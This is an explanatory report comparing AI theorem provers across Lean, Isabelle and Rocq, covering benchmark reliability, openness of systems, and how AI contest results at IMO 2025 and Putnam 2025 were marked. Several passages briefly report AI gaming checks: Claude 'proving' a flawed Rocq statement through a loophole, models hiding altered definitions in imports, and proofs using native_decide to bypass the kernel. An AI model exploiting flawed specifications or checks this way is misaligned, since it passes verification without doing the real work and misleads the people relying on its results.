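On miniF2F, automation in Isabelle and Rocq looks about equally strong. *ProofAug* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a solve rate of 20.9% for Isabelle's Sledgehammer alone, and *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues, 2026) reports 22% for a short list of standard Rocq tactics.

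The size of a step varies even more. A Metamath proof has to include all the routine algebra that `nlinarith` does automatically in Lean. *MiniF2F* reports that OpenAI's GPT-f solved 1.3% of the Metamath test problems with one attempt and 1.6% with eight, and attributes the low rates to the length of typical proofs. Comparing provers across languages by steps or lines of proof therefore makes little sense.

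Training data now favours Lean, the usual language for AI provers, but some of what a model learns in one language helps in another. *ProofWala* (2025) reports that a model trained on Lean and Rocq together proved Rocq theorems in category theory that a Rocq-only model did not. It also identifies Lean theorems with a similar structure in the joint training data.

### One problem in three languages

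Problem B2 of the 2006 Putnam takes a set X of n real numbers. It asks for a proof that some non-empty subset S has a sum within 1/(n + 1) of a whole number. These are the main parts of the statements in *PutnamBench*:

| Part | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers | `X : Finset ℝ` | `X :: "real set"` | `X : seq R` |
| How many | `X.card = n` | `finite X ∧ card X = n` | `uniq X /\ size X = n` |
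| The selection | `S ⊆ X` | `S ⊆ X` | `subseq S X` |
| The bound | `1 / (n + 1)` | `1 / (n + 1)` | `1 / (n%:R + 1)` |

Lean's `Finset` is always finite, but an Isabelle set can be infinite, so the Isabelle version includes the assumption `finite X`. This assumption is harmless but unnecessary, because Isabelle gives infinite sets size 0 and n is positive. The Rocq version uses a list without repetitions and converts whole numbers to reals with `%:R`, a conversion that Lean does automatically.

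The three statements mean the same thing, but a proof of each starts from a different point. A standard proof orders the numbers and considers the n + 1 running totals 0, x₁, x₁ + x₂ and so on. The fractional parts of these totals are n + 1 points on a circle of length 1, so two of them are at most 1/(n + 1) apart. The difference between the two corresponding totals is the sum of a consecutive block of the numbers, and that block is the required subset.

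In Rocq, the numbers come as a list, so they are already in order and a block of the list is a subsequence. In Lean or Isabelle, the prover first has to put the set in order and later turn the block back into a set with the same sum. The mathematical idea is no easier in Rocq, but the proof needs less bookkeeping. Some of this difference comes from how the problem was formalized, since Lean has lists too.

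### Different copies of miniF2F

*ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) kept only the 316 of miniF2F's 488 problems that were usable in Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. miniF2F percentages reported in different languages may therefore cover different problems.

Even within Isabelle, there are several copies of the benchmark. Liu and colleagues, who developed ProofAug, describe OpenAI's original and a copy with added informal proofs, published with an earlier prover, Draft, Sketch, and Prove (DSP). They found many mistakes in both, to different extents. Other researchers had kept using the DSP copy so that their scores would be comparable.

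ProofAug asks a language model for a complete Isabelle proof, keeps the parts that work, and uses automation to fill the gaps. It solved 61.9% of the test problems in the DSP copy. After Liu and colleagues corrected typos in the problems and replaced natural numbers with integers where subtraction could go wrong, the score rose to 66.0%. The best Lean score in their comparison was 65.9%, four points above ProofAug's first score and about level with its second.

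Liu and colleagues suggest that unprovable statements may be one reason Isabelle provers had fallen behind. Their figures don't show how large that effect was, because reaching 66.0% also took up to 2,100 model queries per problem instead of about 1,400. They also repaired only the Isabelle statements. Ospanov and colleagues found 13 unprovable statements in the original Lean test half, so comparing a repaired Isabelle set with an unrepaired Lean set would favor Isabelle.

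Sledgehammer complicates comparisons further because its results depend on the computer. The DSP method originally scored 39.3% with 100 attempts, but 49.2% when Liu and colleagues reran it with another model, other prompts and a different set-up. One difference was that a bug in the earlier software stopped Sledgehammer after about 35 seconds instead of the intended 120. Liu and colleagues warn that reproducing their results requires the same processor, since a slower one gets less done before time runs out.

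### One model in several languages

The simplest way to isolate the effect of the language is to give one model the same problems in each language. *PutnamBench* reports such a test from 2024. With ten attempts per problem, GPT-4o proved one of 640 statements in Lean, one of 640 in Isabelle and one of 412 in Rocq. These scores are too low to rank the languages. In Lean and Rocq, GPT-4o proved Problem B1 from 1988, which depends on choosing three suitable numbers, but in Isabelle it proved B1 from 1986 instead. No method in the study proved the 1988 problem in Isabelle.

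Wu and colleagues tested five models on translating files between four formal languages rather than on solving problems. The models had one attempt at each file and no feedback from the checker. GPT-5.5 was the best at translating proofs, succeeding on 29.7% of small, self-contained files but only 5.2% of files that draw on real libraries.

The library files are also longer, but even after adjusting for length, Wu and colleagues find that the odds of success are about a fifth as high for these files. Sharing a type of logic raises the odds by only about 20%. For translation, at least, the library seems to matter much more than the logic.

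The results for individual languages are harder to interpret. HOL Light accepted 946 of the 1,170 statements that GPT-5.5 translated into it. On miniF2F, Lean accepted only 29 of 948 (3%). Yet the same model, working inside the h1 agent, proved nearly all of PutnamBench in Lean. It can evidently write Lean when it can read error messages and try again, so the low acceptance rate probably reflects small errors in syntax or library names.

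Acceptance also doesn't show that a statement is accurate. Lean accepted 322 miniF2F statements from the five models combined, but an automatic check could prove only 174 of them equivalent to the reference version. Wu and colleagues had no such check for the other languages, so many of the statements behind HOL Light's high acceptance rate may be wrong.

Agents that can revise their work do far better at translation. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. According to the paper, converting the syntax is not enough because the two languages differ in libraries, automation and how they represent objects.

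The 2025 Putnam allows a rough contest-level comparison of Rocq and Lean. Baudart and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 12 problems in Rocq, and it proved 10, at an estimated cost of $1,760 for the whole experiment. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports 12 out of 12 in Lean for an agent that also used Claude. Baudart and colleagues argue that the gap between languages narrows when general-purpose models replace provers trained mainly on Lean. Their result supports this, since AI developers have given Rocq much less attention. The two-problem difference is weak evidence about the languages, because it could be chance and the agents had different tools and budgets.

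The Rocq and Lean statements of Problem A3 were not equivalent at first. The problem is a game in which a player who cannot move loses. The first Rocq version allowed a strategy of never moving, and Claude used this loophole to "prove" the theorem in about an hour. It then spent about nine hours on a strengthened version before concluding that the formulation was flawed. The researchers pointed it to Axiom Math's Lean statement, which requires the player to make a valid move. Claude translated that statement into Rocq and proved it in about an hour.

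### The tools around the language

Models work through an interface, a set of tools for compiling files, viewing the proof state and trying tactics. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge, 2026) varied the interface while keeping the model and the language fixed. A leading model proposed new tools one at a time, and those that helped smaller models were kept. The table compares the resulting tools with an established set and with the compiler alone. The Rocq rows cover the 244 miniF2F test problems, and the Lean row covers 60 problems from PutnamBench. Each attempt was limited to five minutes.

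| Model and language | Compiler only | Established tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Rocq | 17% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Rocq | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Rocq | 43% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Rocq | 54% | 80% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Lean | 33% | 42% | 33% |

Better tools added 33 points to Opus 4.8's score. Much of the gain may come from getting around a rule about imports. Rocq users have to import tactics such as `lia` and `nra`, but the checking rules forbade extra imports to stop models from hiding altered definitions in them. When the interface loaded these tactics in advance, Haiku gained 99 successes and lost 5 in 488 attempts at miniF2F's validation problems. In Lean, the usual import of Mathlib already includes `linarith`, so a comparison between the two languages under that rule would mostly have measured the rule's effect.

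The time limit may matter as much. In earlier work by Baudart and colleagues, the older Opus 4.6 proved 81% of the same 244 problems with only the compiler, nearly twice the rate of Opus 4.8 here. The most likely reasons for the gap are the five-minute limit and the ban on imports.

The new tools did not raise the solve rate in Lean, although they made successful proofs cheaper and faster. Viennot and colleagues can't rule out that Sonnet was trained on Lean solutions to PutnamBench or with the established Lean tools. They developed their tools in Rocq partly to reduce contamination. A model could therefore score higher in Lean because of proofs in its training data, even if Lean were no easier to use.

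### Geometry in a language of its own

A gap in a formal language's library can rule out most of a subject. Google DeepMind gave Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO to AlphaGeometry 2 because of gaps in the geometry in Mathlib, Lean's library. Lean's logic was not the obstacle, since Rocq has a similar logic and its users had already built GeoCoq, a large geometry library that PutnamBench used. Mathlib still had enough geometry for Hubert and colleagues to run AlphaProof on PutnamBench's geometry problems and on IMO problems that mix geometry with combinatorics.

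AlphaGeometry 2's language describes a diagram through its points and the relations between them, such as three points on a line or two equal angles. The small vocabulary keeps the search manageable but limits which problems people can state. Chervonyi and colleagues extended the original language to moving points and to linear equations between angles, ratios or distances, which raised its coverage of IMO geometry problems from 66% to 88%. The remaining problems involved solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an arbitrary number of points, all of which Lean can express in principle.

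A proof in this language can't use theorems from Mathlib, and its correctness depends on the geometry program's own rules instead of Lean's kernel. The 28 points from 2024 therefore come from two sets of proofs, each checked in a different way.

Seed-Prover and Aristotle, both from 2025, also treated geometry separately, each combining a Lean prover with a dedicated geometry engine. LEAP instead attempted geometry in Lean, with little success. But general languages can handle some contest geometry. The Rocq proofs for the 2025 Putnam include the geometry problem B1, which took Claude 570 lines. If a total includes geometry from a specialised engine, developers should also report a separate score for the general prover, because others may have left geometry out or attempted it in Lean.

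### Lean is not one fixed language

Lean 4, the current version, cannot run Lean 3 files. HyperTree Proof Search's miniF2F score dates from the Lean 3 period, so even a table of "Lean results" can mix two languages. When *PutnamBench* tested GPT-4o in Lean 4, the prompt explained how it differs from Lean 3, but the model still often wrote Lean 3, so some of its failures came from using the wrong version.

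Mathlib changes more gradually, but its changes can still break proofs. In November 2025, Timothy Chow copied AlphaProof's proof of 2018 Putnam Problem B5 from the Nature paper's supplement. The proof failed at `field_simp`, a tactic that simplifies expressions with fractions. In the discussion Wieser had opened, Alex Meiburg explained that the tactic had since changed substantially and suggested a replacement.

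The original proof may have been correct despite the failure. Wieser replied that the first version of the formal-imo repository records which Lean version the team used, and that the paper links to the exact version of PutnamBench. Anyone can rerun the proof with those versions. Without such records, an outsider could not easily tell whether a proof had never worked or had stopped working because Lean or the benchmark changed.

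Two provers tested on the same day can also have different libraries. Google DeepMind gave AlphaProof about 100 extra elementary theorems, some definitions, and tactics for routine simplifications. Many of these later became part of Mathlib. The additions were general-purpose, but a prover using the standard library at the time would not have had them.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

To test whether a model proves more in Lean than in Isabelle, a researcher would need the same problems in both languages, with errors corrected in each version. Someone who knows both languages would have to compare each pair of statements and check whether both supply the answer. The model should also get the same kinds of feedback and library search in both languages, and the report should name the exact versions of the languages and libraries.

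Equal token budgets would not be enough, because Sledgehammer also uses processor time, which token counts leave out. A limit in dollars could cover both, provided the researcher also states the hardware and the time limits. The checks also need adapting, because Lean's list of three permitted axioms doesn't carry over to Rocq. Of Claude's ten Putnam proofs in Rocq, five used no axioms and the others relied on standard ones for classical logic or the real numbers.

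It is hard to equalise what a commercial model has already learned about each language, so even a careful experiment would show only how well that model works in Lean and Isabelle today, not whether one language is inherently easier. That result would still help someone choosing a tool. A comparison for that purpose should give each language its best available automation and interface. Beyond that, it needs only matching problems, reliable checks and the same total cost.

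## What is a fair comparison between proprietary and open systems?

A comparison can match problems, checks and costs only if developers disclose what they ran. Companies keep many leading provers private, and developers may publish only part of a system they call open. In January 2026, Junqi Liu announced Numina-Lean-Agent as an open-source framework running on Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. In the discussion that began with Liu (2026), *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, Patrick Massot asked what "open source" meant for a system that relies on those models. Kelly Davis, who had not worked on Numina-Lean-Agent, replied that the term normally covers only the code in the repository.

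### What can be open

| Part | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the same model on new problems, even years later |
| Code | Repeat the method, or try it with another model |
| Training data | Look for test problems and their solutions |
| Proofs | Confirm each success |
| Formal statements | Check that the system attempted the right problems |
| Budgets | Compare costs, including the cost of failures |
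| Record of human help | Separate the system's work from its developers' |

Developers can publish any of these without the others. For example, few release their training data. *NanoProof* (2026) describes a prover with public weights, data and training code, but it solves only 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems, while the best systems solve nearly all of them. According to *NanoProof*, stronger open-weight provers come without their training data or training pipeline. Researchers who want to search a prover's whole training set for test problems may therefore have to use a much weaker system.

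Open code lets critics test a system under their own rules. Moalla and colleagues reran the agent AxProverBase and, across nine runs, found 35 accepted proofs that relied on `native_decide`, the tactic that bypasses the kernel. Their checker would have rejected these proofs, so they excluded them from one comparison.

Outsiders can also test a closed system if its developer gives them access. Kung and colleagues ran Harmonic's Aristotle on Lean-IMO-Bench this way. But a company can replace or withdraw a model it hosts, and then nobody else can repeat the test.

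### Where the main provers stand

Chung and colleagues classify provers by whether the underlying model and the code around it are public. The table follows their classification where they give one.

| Prover | Developer | Weights | Code to run it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Google DeepMind | Closed | Pseudocode only | Benchmark statements, contest proofs, average compute |
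| Seed-Prover | ByteDance | Closed | Closed | Lean statements for the 2025 IMO |
| Aristotle | Harmonic | Closed | Closed | Results from outside tests |
| AxiomProver | Axiom Math | Closed | Closed | Putnam 2025 proofs, with times and token counts |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek | Open | Open | Benchmark proofs |
| Kimina-Prover | Project Numina and Moonshot AI | Open | Open | Benchmark proofs |
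| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Princeton-led team | Open | Open | Number of attempts |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Project Numina | Closed | Open | Prompts |
| Goedel-Architect | Princeton-led team | Open | Open | Total spending |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 are language models with extra training in Lean. Each reads a formal statement and writes a whole proof. DeepSeek trained its model to break a theorem into subgoals, and a Princeton-led team trained Goedel-Prover-V2 to correct its own proofs. All three did well on miniF2F but poorly on PutnamBench, where Goedel-Prover-V2, the best of them, solved 13.0% of the problems with 184 attempts at each.

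The closed systems do more than write one proof at a time. Seed-Prover uses a model that ByteDance trained to sketch a proof and refine it over many rounds. Harmonic also built Aristotle around its own prover. AxiomProver is a group of agents that work together without human direction, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. The company lists the time and tokens used for each problem, such as 110 minutes and 7 million tokens for Problem A1, and marks the solutions that arrived after the exam had ended. This is unusually detailed for a closed system, but outsiders can't calculate the cost from a token count without knowing which models were used.

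Numina-Lean-Agent has public code, but all its reasoning comes from commercial models. It runs Claude Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude can call Gemini 3 Pro to write and check proofs in ordinary language, or query another model for advice. Moalla and colleagues report that the full system proved all 12 Putnam 2025 problems, but that it proved only 4 without the Gemini tool. Its score therefore depends heavily on models that Project Numina doesn't control.

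### The strongest open prover in late 2026

If a system counts as open when its model's weights are public, the strongest open prover is probably NEAR AI's agent. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites the PutnamBench leaderboard of 30 September 2026, where the agent had proved all 672 statements using DeepSeek V4. In November, the proving service EUREKA, which uses a newer DeepSeek model, scored too close to that for PutnamBench to show which is better.

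Among provers whose weights and code are both public, Goedel-Architect is a strong and well-documented choice. It first writes a blueprint, a plan of definitions and lemmas that lead to the theorem, and then works on the lemmas in parallel. When a lemma fails, the prover reports whether it seems false or just too hard, and the system revises the whole plan. Goedel-Architect solved 200 PutnamBench problems with its first blueprint and 508 in total with up to 16 revisions. With written proofs as a guide and more attempts, it solved 597, or 88.8%.

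Only some of Goedel-Architect's results come entirely from open models. Its 88.8% on PutnamBench does, because DeepSeek's open-weight models wrote the guiding proofs. On miniF2F, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the guiding proofs for the last two problems, so the fully open score is 99.2%, not the 100% that Chung and colleagues also report. A later version proved 642 PutnamBench statements, but it also used Gemini.

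The blueprint may matter less than the model. Moalla and colleagues' h1, which imposes no plan, proved 598 PutnamBench statements with DeepSeek V4 Flash, one more than Goedel-Architect's best fully open result.

### AlphaProof against the open provers of 2025

The table below gives part of the comparison in Hubert and colleagues' AlphaProof paper. The PutnamBench column covers only the 189 problems they kept out of AlphaProof's training.

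| System | Budget per problem | miniF2F test | PutnamBench test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | Not given | 80.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Not given | 88.9% | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof with TTRL | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek had published a score for the whole of PutnamBench, and comparing it with AlphaProof's score on 189 problems would have been misleading. Hubert and colleagues therefore recounted the results of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover on those 189 problems, which was possible only because both teams had published their proofs. The recount lowered DeepSeek's score from about 7% to 5.3%. Hubert and colleagues also warn that the miniF2F scores come from different versions of that benchmark, and state that AlphaProof's budgets leave out its main training.

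The budgets are still very unequal. AlphaProof's 56.1% took an average of 500 TPU-days per problem, while DeepSeek's model had up to 1,024 attempts at writing a proof. The row for two TPU-minutes is more informative because AlphaProof probably had the smaller budget there. DeepSeek's larger model has 671 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as AlphaProof's network, and writing hundreds of long proofs with it almost certainly takes more than two minutes on one chip. AlphaProof solved about 53 of the 189 problems on that budget, compared with DeepSeek's 10. The extra computation increased its lead from about five times DeepSeek's score to more than ten.

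Training is a more likely explanation. AlphaProof had 180,000 TPU-days of compute behind it and also practised on the rest of PutnamBench, which may have taught it the benchmark's style of writing statements even though it had not seen the test problems. DeepSeek's model may also have used some of its attempts on faulty statements that PutnamBench's maintainers later corrected, but a few such problems would not account for the gap.

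The miniF2F column supports a weaker conclusion, because AlphaProof was tested on a corrected copy of the benchmark, which may explain some of its lead over DeepSeek there.

The table also leaves out newer results. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 but published these scores in November 2025, and the two open provers date from April 2025. By the time the paper appeared, Goedel-Prover-V2 had reached 13.0% on PutnamBench and the closed Seed-Prover 50.4%. Slow journal publication may explain these omissions. Even so, a reader in November 2025 could have concluded that AlphaProof was ten times as good as its nearest rival, when Seed-Prover was about as good.

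The percentages become even harder to compare when they are copied into other tables. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, ranks AlphaProof's 56.1% above Seed-Prover's 50.4% in its *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench* table without separating the 189-problem test set from the full benchmark. The gap is within the margin of error for 189 problems, so the order could easily be reversed.

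A later comparison favours the open side. Moalla and colleagues tested h1 on 100 formal research conjectures that people had already settled on paper. With the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 matched AlphaProof's published score of 50 on this set with a spending limit of less than 30 cents per problem, and eventually reached 64. An AlphaProof-level prover is therefore now cheap to use. The result doesn't show that h1's method is better than AlphaProof's, because DeepSeek's model is much newer and may have been trained on some of the solutions.

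### Changing only the model

Researchers can compare an open model with a closed one by running both inside the same agent. Asher and colleagues gave seven models one attempt at each of 52 lemmas from university mathematics, with the same tools and a 30-minute limit. The three open-weight models proved between 45 and 49 lemmas, and the four closed models proved between 49 and 52. Asher and colleagues consider these differences too small to rank the models reliably.

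Service problems caused part of the gap. Network timeouts caused three of DeepSeek V4 Flash's five failures, and an unresponsive hosting company caused three of DeepSeek V4 Pro's seven. It makes sense to count these failures when choosing a service, but not when comparing the models' ability to prove theorems. DeepSeek V4 Flash was by far the cheapest model, at 4 cents per solved lemma compared with 53 cents for Claude Opus 4.8.

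The models differ more on harder problems. On FATE-X, a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, h1 proved 43 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 90 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The second run cost much more, so the budgets were not equal here either.

### Is a published proof enough?

One response to these difficulties is that secrecy about the method matters little, since anyone can check a published proof in Lean. Moalla and colleagues argue similarly when explaining why they ran most of their tests only once. Their main claim is that a simple agent can reach a certain score at a certain cost, and one run with verified proofs is enough to show this. Likewise, if the developer of a closed system publishes a valid proof, the theorem is true no matter how the proof was produced.

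Contest theorems are already known to be true, because people proved them before setting the exam. The interesting claim is that a machine found the proof, and the kernel's check doesn't show who wrote it. When its origin is unclear, a new proof of a 1988 Putnam problem is much less valuable than a proof of an open problem, which is valuable whoever found it.

A solve rate also depends on how many runs the developers made and which ones they reported. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with Claude Opus 4.6 four times on FormalQualBench, a set of 23 graduate-level theorems, and it proved 7, 6, 8 and 6 of them. If they had published only the best run, all eight proofs would have been valid, but readers would not have known that the average was 6.75. They use the best run when comparing h1 with another system, but they label it as such and give all four scores.

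Pooling results has a similar effect. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* reports that the best set-up of its coding agents proved 213 PutnamBench problems, while all its set-ups together proved 220. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if the set-ups had overlapped less in the problems they solved. Logical Intelligence built up Aleph Prover's score of 637 in stages, with separate statistics for the first 500 problems and the next 137. A reader given only the 637 proofs couldn't tell whether they came from a single run.

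On a fixed benchmark, readers can count the problems a system failed to solve. When developers choose their own problems, readers can do this only if the developers report how many the system attempted. For example, h1 settled eight conjectures that had been marked as open in a public collection. Moalla and colleagues report that it attempted 236, which gives a success rate of about 3%.

### Who chose the settings?

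Human help is harder to detect. Numina-Lean-Agent's paper reports different budgets for different Putnam problems and describes a special arrangement of subagents for Problem A5. In the discussion that Liu opened, Joseph Myers asked who had made these choices, and when. If the developers froze the system before the exam and it made every later choice itself, he would call the result a genuine AI solution. If they kept adjusting the settings after looking at failed attempts, he thought it would be more like a collaboration between people and AI. He described an intermediate case, where people choose the settings after seeing the problems but run the system only once.

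Liu replied that the team had calculated the budgets after the proofs were finished. He said nobody had intervened in the proof of A5, and that the agent had decided by itself to put a subgoal in a separate file. But he did not say who had decided to use subagents for A5, or how many attempts had already failed. Moalla and colleagues describe the switch to subagents as the developers' decision and add that the system received a hint from GPT-5.2. Both accounts could be true if the developers turned on the subagents and the agent then decided how to divide the work.

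h1 later proved A5 with GPT-5.2 alone in a single run, for $81.52. The problem was evidently within reach of the models of the time, but this says nothing about how much Numina's developers helped their own system. Lean would accept the proof in any of Myers's cases.

Secrecy is mostly harmless if the claim is that a theorem has a proof, but not if the claim is that one prover is better than another. Open code isn't always enough to judge such a comparison. Numina's code and prompts were public, and Myers still had to ask for more information. A closed system can provide better evidence. AlphaProof's weights are private, but the frozen settings and outside judges of its 2024 IMO run ruled out most kinds of selection and adjustment.

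### What leaderboards ask for

The *PutnamBench* leaderboard requires developers to supply a paper or preprint describing their general method. A general description is enough, so closed systems such as Aleph Prover can take first place. The leaderboard separates results obtained with supplied answers from those obtained without them, but it lists entries with very different budgets together.

In late 2024, PutnamBench's maintainers also asked entrants, in their instructions, not to share proofs publicly as confirmation. This fits Tsoukalas's aim of keeping proofs out of training data, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results and would have prevented the recount in the AlphaProof paper. One compromise is to give the proofs to the maintainers privately and publish only the names of the solved problems. Anyone could then recalculate a score for a subset, and the list would not help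 a model solve the problems.

Other leaderboards and contests check or limit different things. lean-eval's automatic checks give strong evidence that the proofs are valid, but no evidence about how they were produced. FormalQualBench limits systems to four hours per problem, which makes their times comparable but not their costs.

Even with a time limit, results can also depend on how well each group runs a rival's system. Math Inc., which developed a competing system, reported that Claude Code proved 4 of the 23 theorems. Moalla and colleagues got it to prove 7, apparently with the same model, after turning on a feature that checks whether the work is finished.

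The 2019 IMO Grand Challenge had the strictest rule, requiring entrants to publish their code before the contest. This would prevent developers from quietly changing a system after seeing the problems. It would also exclude much of the field from the ranking, including AlphaProof, Seed-Prover, Aristotle and AxiomProver.

### A minimum for ranking two systems

Requiring full openness would make most comparisons impossible, and accepting a percentage on its own makes them unreliable. Two systems can reasonably share a ranking if the developers of both disclose:

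- the exact version of the formal statements, and whether these include the answers;
- the result for every problem in the benchmark, solved or unsolved;
- a proof for each solved problem, either in public or to the maintainers, checked with the same tool and the same permitted axioms;
- the number of runs and their total cost, including failed runs;
- every model involved, with its training cutoff;
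- every choice that people made after seeing the problems or earlier results.

Developers can meet all of these conditions without releasing weights, code or training data. Researchers need those to reproduce a method or build on it, but not to decide which of two systems did better. They do need to know which models the systems use. When Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with an unpublished Google DeepMind agent, they had to guess that the agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they couldn't be sure whether they were comparing two agents or two models.

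Outsiders still have to trust the developers about the number of runs and the amount of human help. Testing the system independently, or freezing it before the problems are written, removes much of that doubt. Where neither is possible, a large gap is more convincing than a small one. AlphaProof's lead over DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is convincing even though the comparison falls short of this minimum, because the lead is fivefold at AlphaProof's smallest budget, but its lead over Seed-Prover is not. ByteDance would only have to publish which of the 189 test problems Seed-Prover solved to make a start on that comparison.

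## What have AI systems scored in contests since 2024, and who marked them?

A live contest removes two of the doubts about benchmarks, because the problems are new and their release date is known. But since 2025 the best-known AI entrants at the IMO have written their proofs in ordinary language, which Lean's kernel can't check, so their scores depend on who marked the proofs and how strictly.

### IMO 2025

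OpenAI, Google DeepMind, ByteDance and Harmonic all reported results on the 2025 problems, each under different conditions.

| System | Result | Form of proof | Time | Marker | Disclosed help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | 35 points | Natural language | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former medallists | No tools or internet |
| Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 points | Natural language | Contest time | IMO coordinators | Past solutions and general hints |
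| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | 30 points, and a fifth full solution later | Lean | Three days | IMO, for the 30 points | Separate geometry engine |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | Five problems | Lean | Announced nine days after the closing ceremony | Lean's kernel | Separate geometry engine |

OpenAI announced its score on 19 July in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. The model read the official problem statements, worked in two contest-length sessions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently, then agreed on the scores. OpenAI also said it had reached this level through general-purpose methods rather than techniques designed for one task.

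Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, for an advanced version of its reasoning model Gemini Deep Think. Dawn (2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the 35 points and said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. Google disclosed more help than OpenAI did. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the model had extra thinking time, a collection of past solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. Training on the collection would be much like a student's preparation, but consulting it while solving the problems would be an aid that contestants are not allowed.

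Both systems solved Problems 1 to 5 but failed on Problem 6, scoring 35 points. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* describes the exam as five easy-to-medium problems and one "brutal" one, so 35 was an unsurprising score for a strong entrant. The gold cut-off was also 35, so either company would have received silver if it had lost one point on any of the five proofs.

The models that the public could use that July were much weaker. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests language models on new contests, reports that all of them scored below 40%, or at most 16 points, when bronze required 19. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. Outside researchers then got the same model to solve the first five problems, but some of their prompts suggested a method, such as induction for Problem 1 and coordinates for the geometry in Problem 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores that year are therefore hard to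 interpret without knowing the prompts used.

ByteDance and Harmonic entered Lean provers, with a dedicated engine for the geometry problem. Within three days, Seed-Prover solved four problems completely and part of Problem 1, and ByteDance reported an official score of 30, enough for silver. Human markers must have awarded the two points for Problem 1, since a Lean check can't award partial credit for an unfinished proof. Seed-Prover completed that proof after the deadline, so ByteDance's later total of five problems fairly describes what the system could prove but isn't a contest score.

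Harmonic announced on 28 July that Aristotle had also solved five problems, with the proofs checked in Lean rather than officially marked. The proofs existed by that date, but without running times, nobody can tell how many Aristotle would have finished in nine hours or in ByteDance's three days. The two companies could have proved identical statements, because Myers had posted a shared Lean version of the problems on the second day of the contest.

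### The dispute over certification

Some of the people who marked the 2025 contest objected to the AI companies' conduct. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by one of them, complains that one company published its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At a dinner right after the ceremony, employees of another company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The post calls any claim of official grading a misrepresentation "at best", because asking a couple of coordinators for their opinion is very different from marking through channels that all the officials have endorsed.

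In ordinary coordination, the leaders and coordinators each assess every script separately before they meet, according to the IMO's *Regulations* (2025). Another coordinator from 2025 stressed that the markers of a problem also consult each other and their captain, so that every team loses the same number of points for similar gaps. A coordinator reading a proof at a dinner table can say whether it seems right, but can't reproduce any of these steps.

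Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that coordinators and experts had "officially graded and certified" the company's result, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. It is less clear how closely the marking followed the usual procedure. Under the regulations, for example, a leader is expected to defend the contestant's work, but there is no provision for a leader to represent a company's model.

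Hassabis and OpenAI also disagreed about when companies were free to publish. In a statement that Willison quotes, Hassabis said Google had waited because the IMO's board had originally asked all AI labs to hold back until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that his company had spoken to a board member beforehand and had waited until after the ceremony, as that person asked. Both accounts can be true if the board's full request never reached OpenAI. OpenAI announced a gold-level score first, but Google was the first to announce one that the IMO had confirmed.

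However, Dolinar said in a statement quoted by Scientific American that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computation, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. The confirmed score of 35 points still stood, because a marker can confirm that five proofs are correct without knowing how many drafts of each the model wrote.

The IMO also could not tell how many companies had tried the problems without reporting their results. A contestant's zero on a problem appears on the IMO's website, but a company could withhold a poor result. *IMO 2025* therefore calls for public test conditions set by an arbiter outside the AI companies. Terence Tao had a similar concern and declined to comment on any self-reported result unless the developers had disclosed their method before the contest.

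OpenAI and Google both published their solutions, so anyone with enough mathematics can look for gaps in them. But people outside the companies can't check any extra thinking time, hints or discarded drafts.

### Putnam 2025

Axiom Math avoided some of these problems at the Putnam competition on 6 December 2025. According to the company's *AxiomProver Solves All Problems at Putnam 2025* (2026), staff at its office received each half of the exam from an official Putnam proctor after that half had begun. The company's prover, AxiomProver, then worked on the problems in Lean. It solved 8 of the 12 by the end of the exam, at 4 p.m. Pacific time, and the other four over the following days.

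The eight solutions would have earned 80 of the 120 points with full credit, but the official markers did not mark them. Lean checked the proofs, and Zhao adds that, according to the company, they also passed SafeVerify, which compares a submission with a reference statement.

Axiom Math's count of eight includes Problem A2, which took AxiomProver 185 minutes, although the morning session lasts 180. If that is elapsed time, AxiomProver finished A2 after the students had handed in their morning papers. The company seems to have counted every solution finished before the afternoon session ended. This is a small concession, and readers can spot it only because Axiom Math published the times.

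Numina-Lean-Agent also scored 12 out of 12, a result Project Numina announced in January 2026. Lean's kernel again checked the proofs. The agent had no exam time limit, and it is unclear how much its developers adjusted it along the way. AxiomProver was the first of the two to solve the whole paper, and only it has a score from the end of the exam. Both results show equally well that an AI system could prove all 12 statements.

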